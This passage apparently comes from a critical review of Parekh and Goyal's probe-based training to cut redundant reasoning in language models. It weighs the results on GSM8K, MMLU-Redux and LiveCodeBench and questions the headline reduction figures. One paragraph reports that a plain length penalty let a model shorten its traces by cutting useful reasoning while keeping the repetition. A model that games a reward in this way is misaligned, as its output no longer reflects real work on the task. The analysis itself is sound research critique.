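| ToolUse (choosing and calling tools) | 68 | 52.7% to 46.8% of planning blocks | 18% shorter | 52.9% to 55.9% |
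| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7% to 7.6% | 4% shorter | 21.4% to 18.3% |

Parekh and Goyal report this as a reduction of 11–100%. The 100% is a drop from three traces out of 500 to none on GSM8K, and the 50% on MMLU-Redux is a drop from eight traces to four. The drop is large and clear only on LiveCodeBench. A separate language model without access to the probe's scores also classified 73 out of 100 LiveCodeBench traces as free of such padding, compared with 49.

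Three redundant traces can't account for a 19% fall in average length on GSM8K. Either the probe missed most of the redundant text, or the training shortened the reasoning in some other way. Parekh and Goyal trained each version only once, so the fall could also be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

The filter's effect on programming accuracy depends on the measure. When the final model always chose the most probable token, it solved 24 of 131 problems with the filter and 28 without it. That difference is too small to establish that the removed text had been useful. With sampled answers, the best accuracy during training was 37% with the filter and 30% without it.

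A plain penalty on length produced the shortest programming traces, but the share that the probe flagged rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. A model can satisfy such a penalty by cutting useful reasoning and keeping the repetition.

These results support the idea that some of the tail is habit, since training removed much of the flagged text on LiveCodeBench without a clear loss of accuracy. They don't rule out that the tail also includes useful checking. The label "redundant" depends on an answer key, which the model doesn't have when it decides whether to check its work. Parekh and Goyal argue that their method preserves self-correction because it keeps everything up to the first correct answer. But if the model then abandons that answer and later returns to it, the method counts that correction as redundant too.

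Such training would also complicate a test for satisficing, because a model that has lost rewards for continuing after a correct answer may end its traces promptly, as a satisficer would. To find out whether the model stops because its answer has reached a reservation level, a researcher would still need to use options of known value and vary how soon a good one appears.
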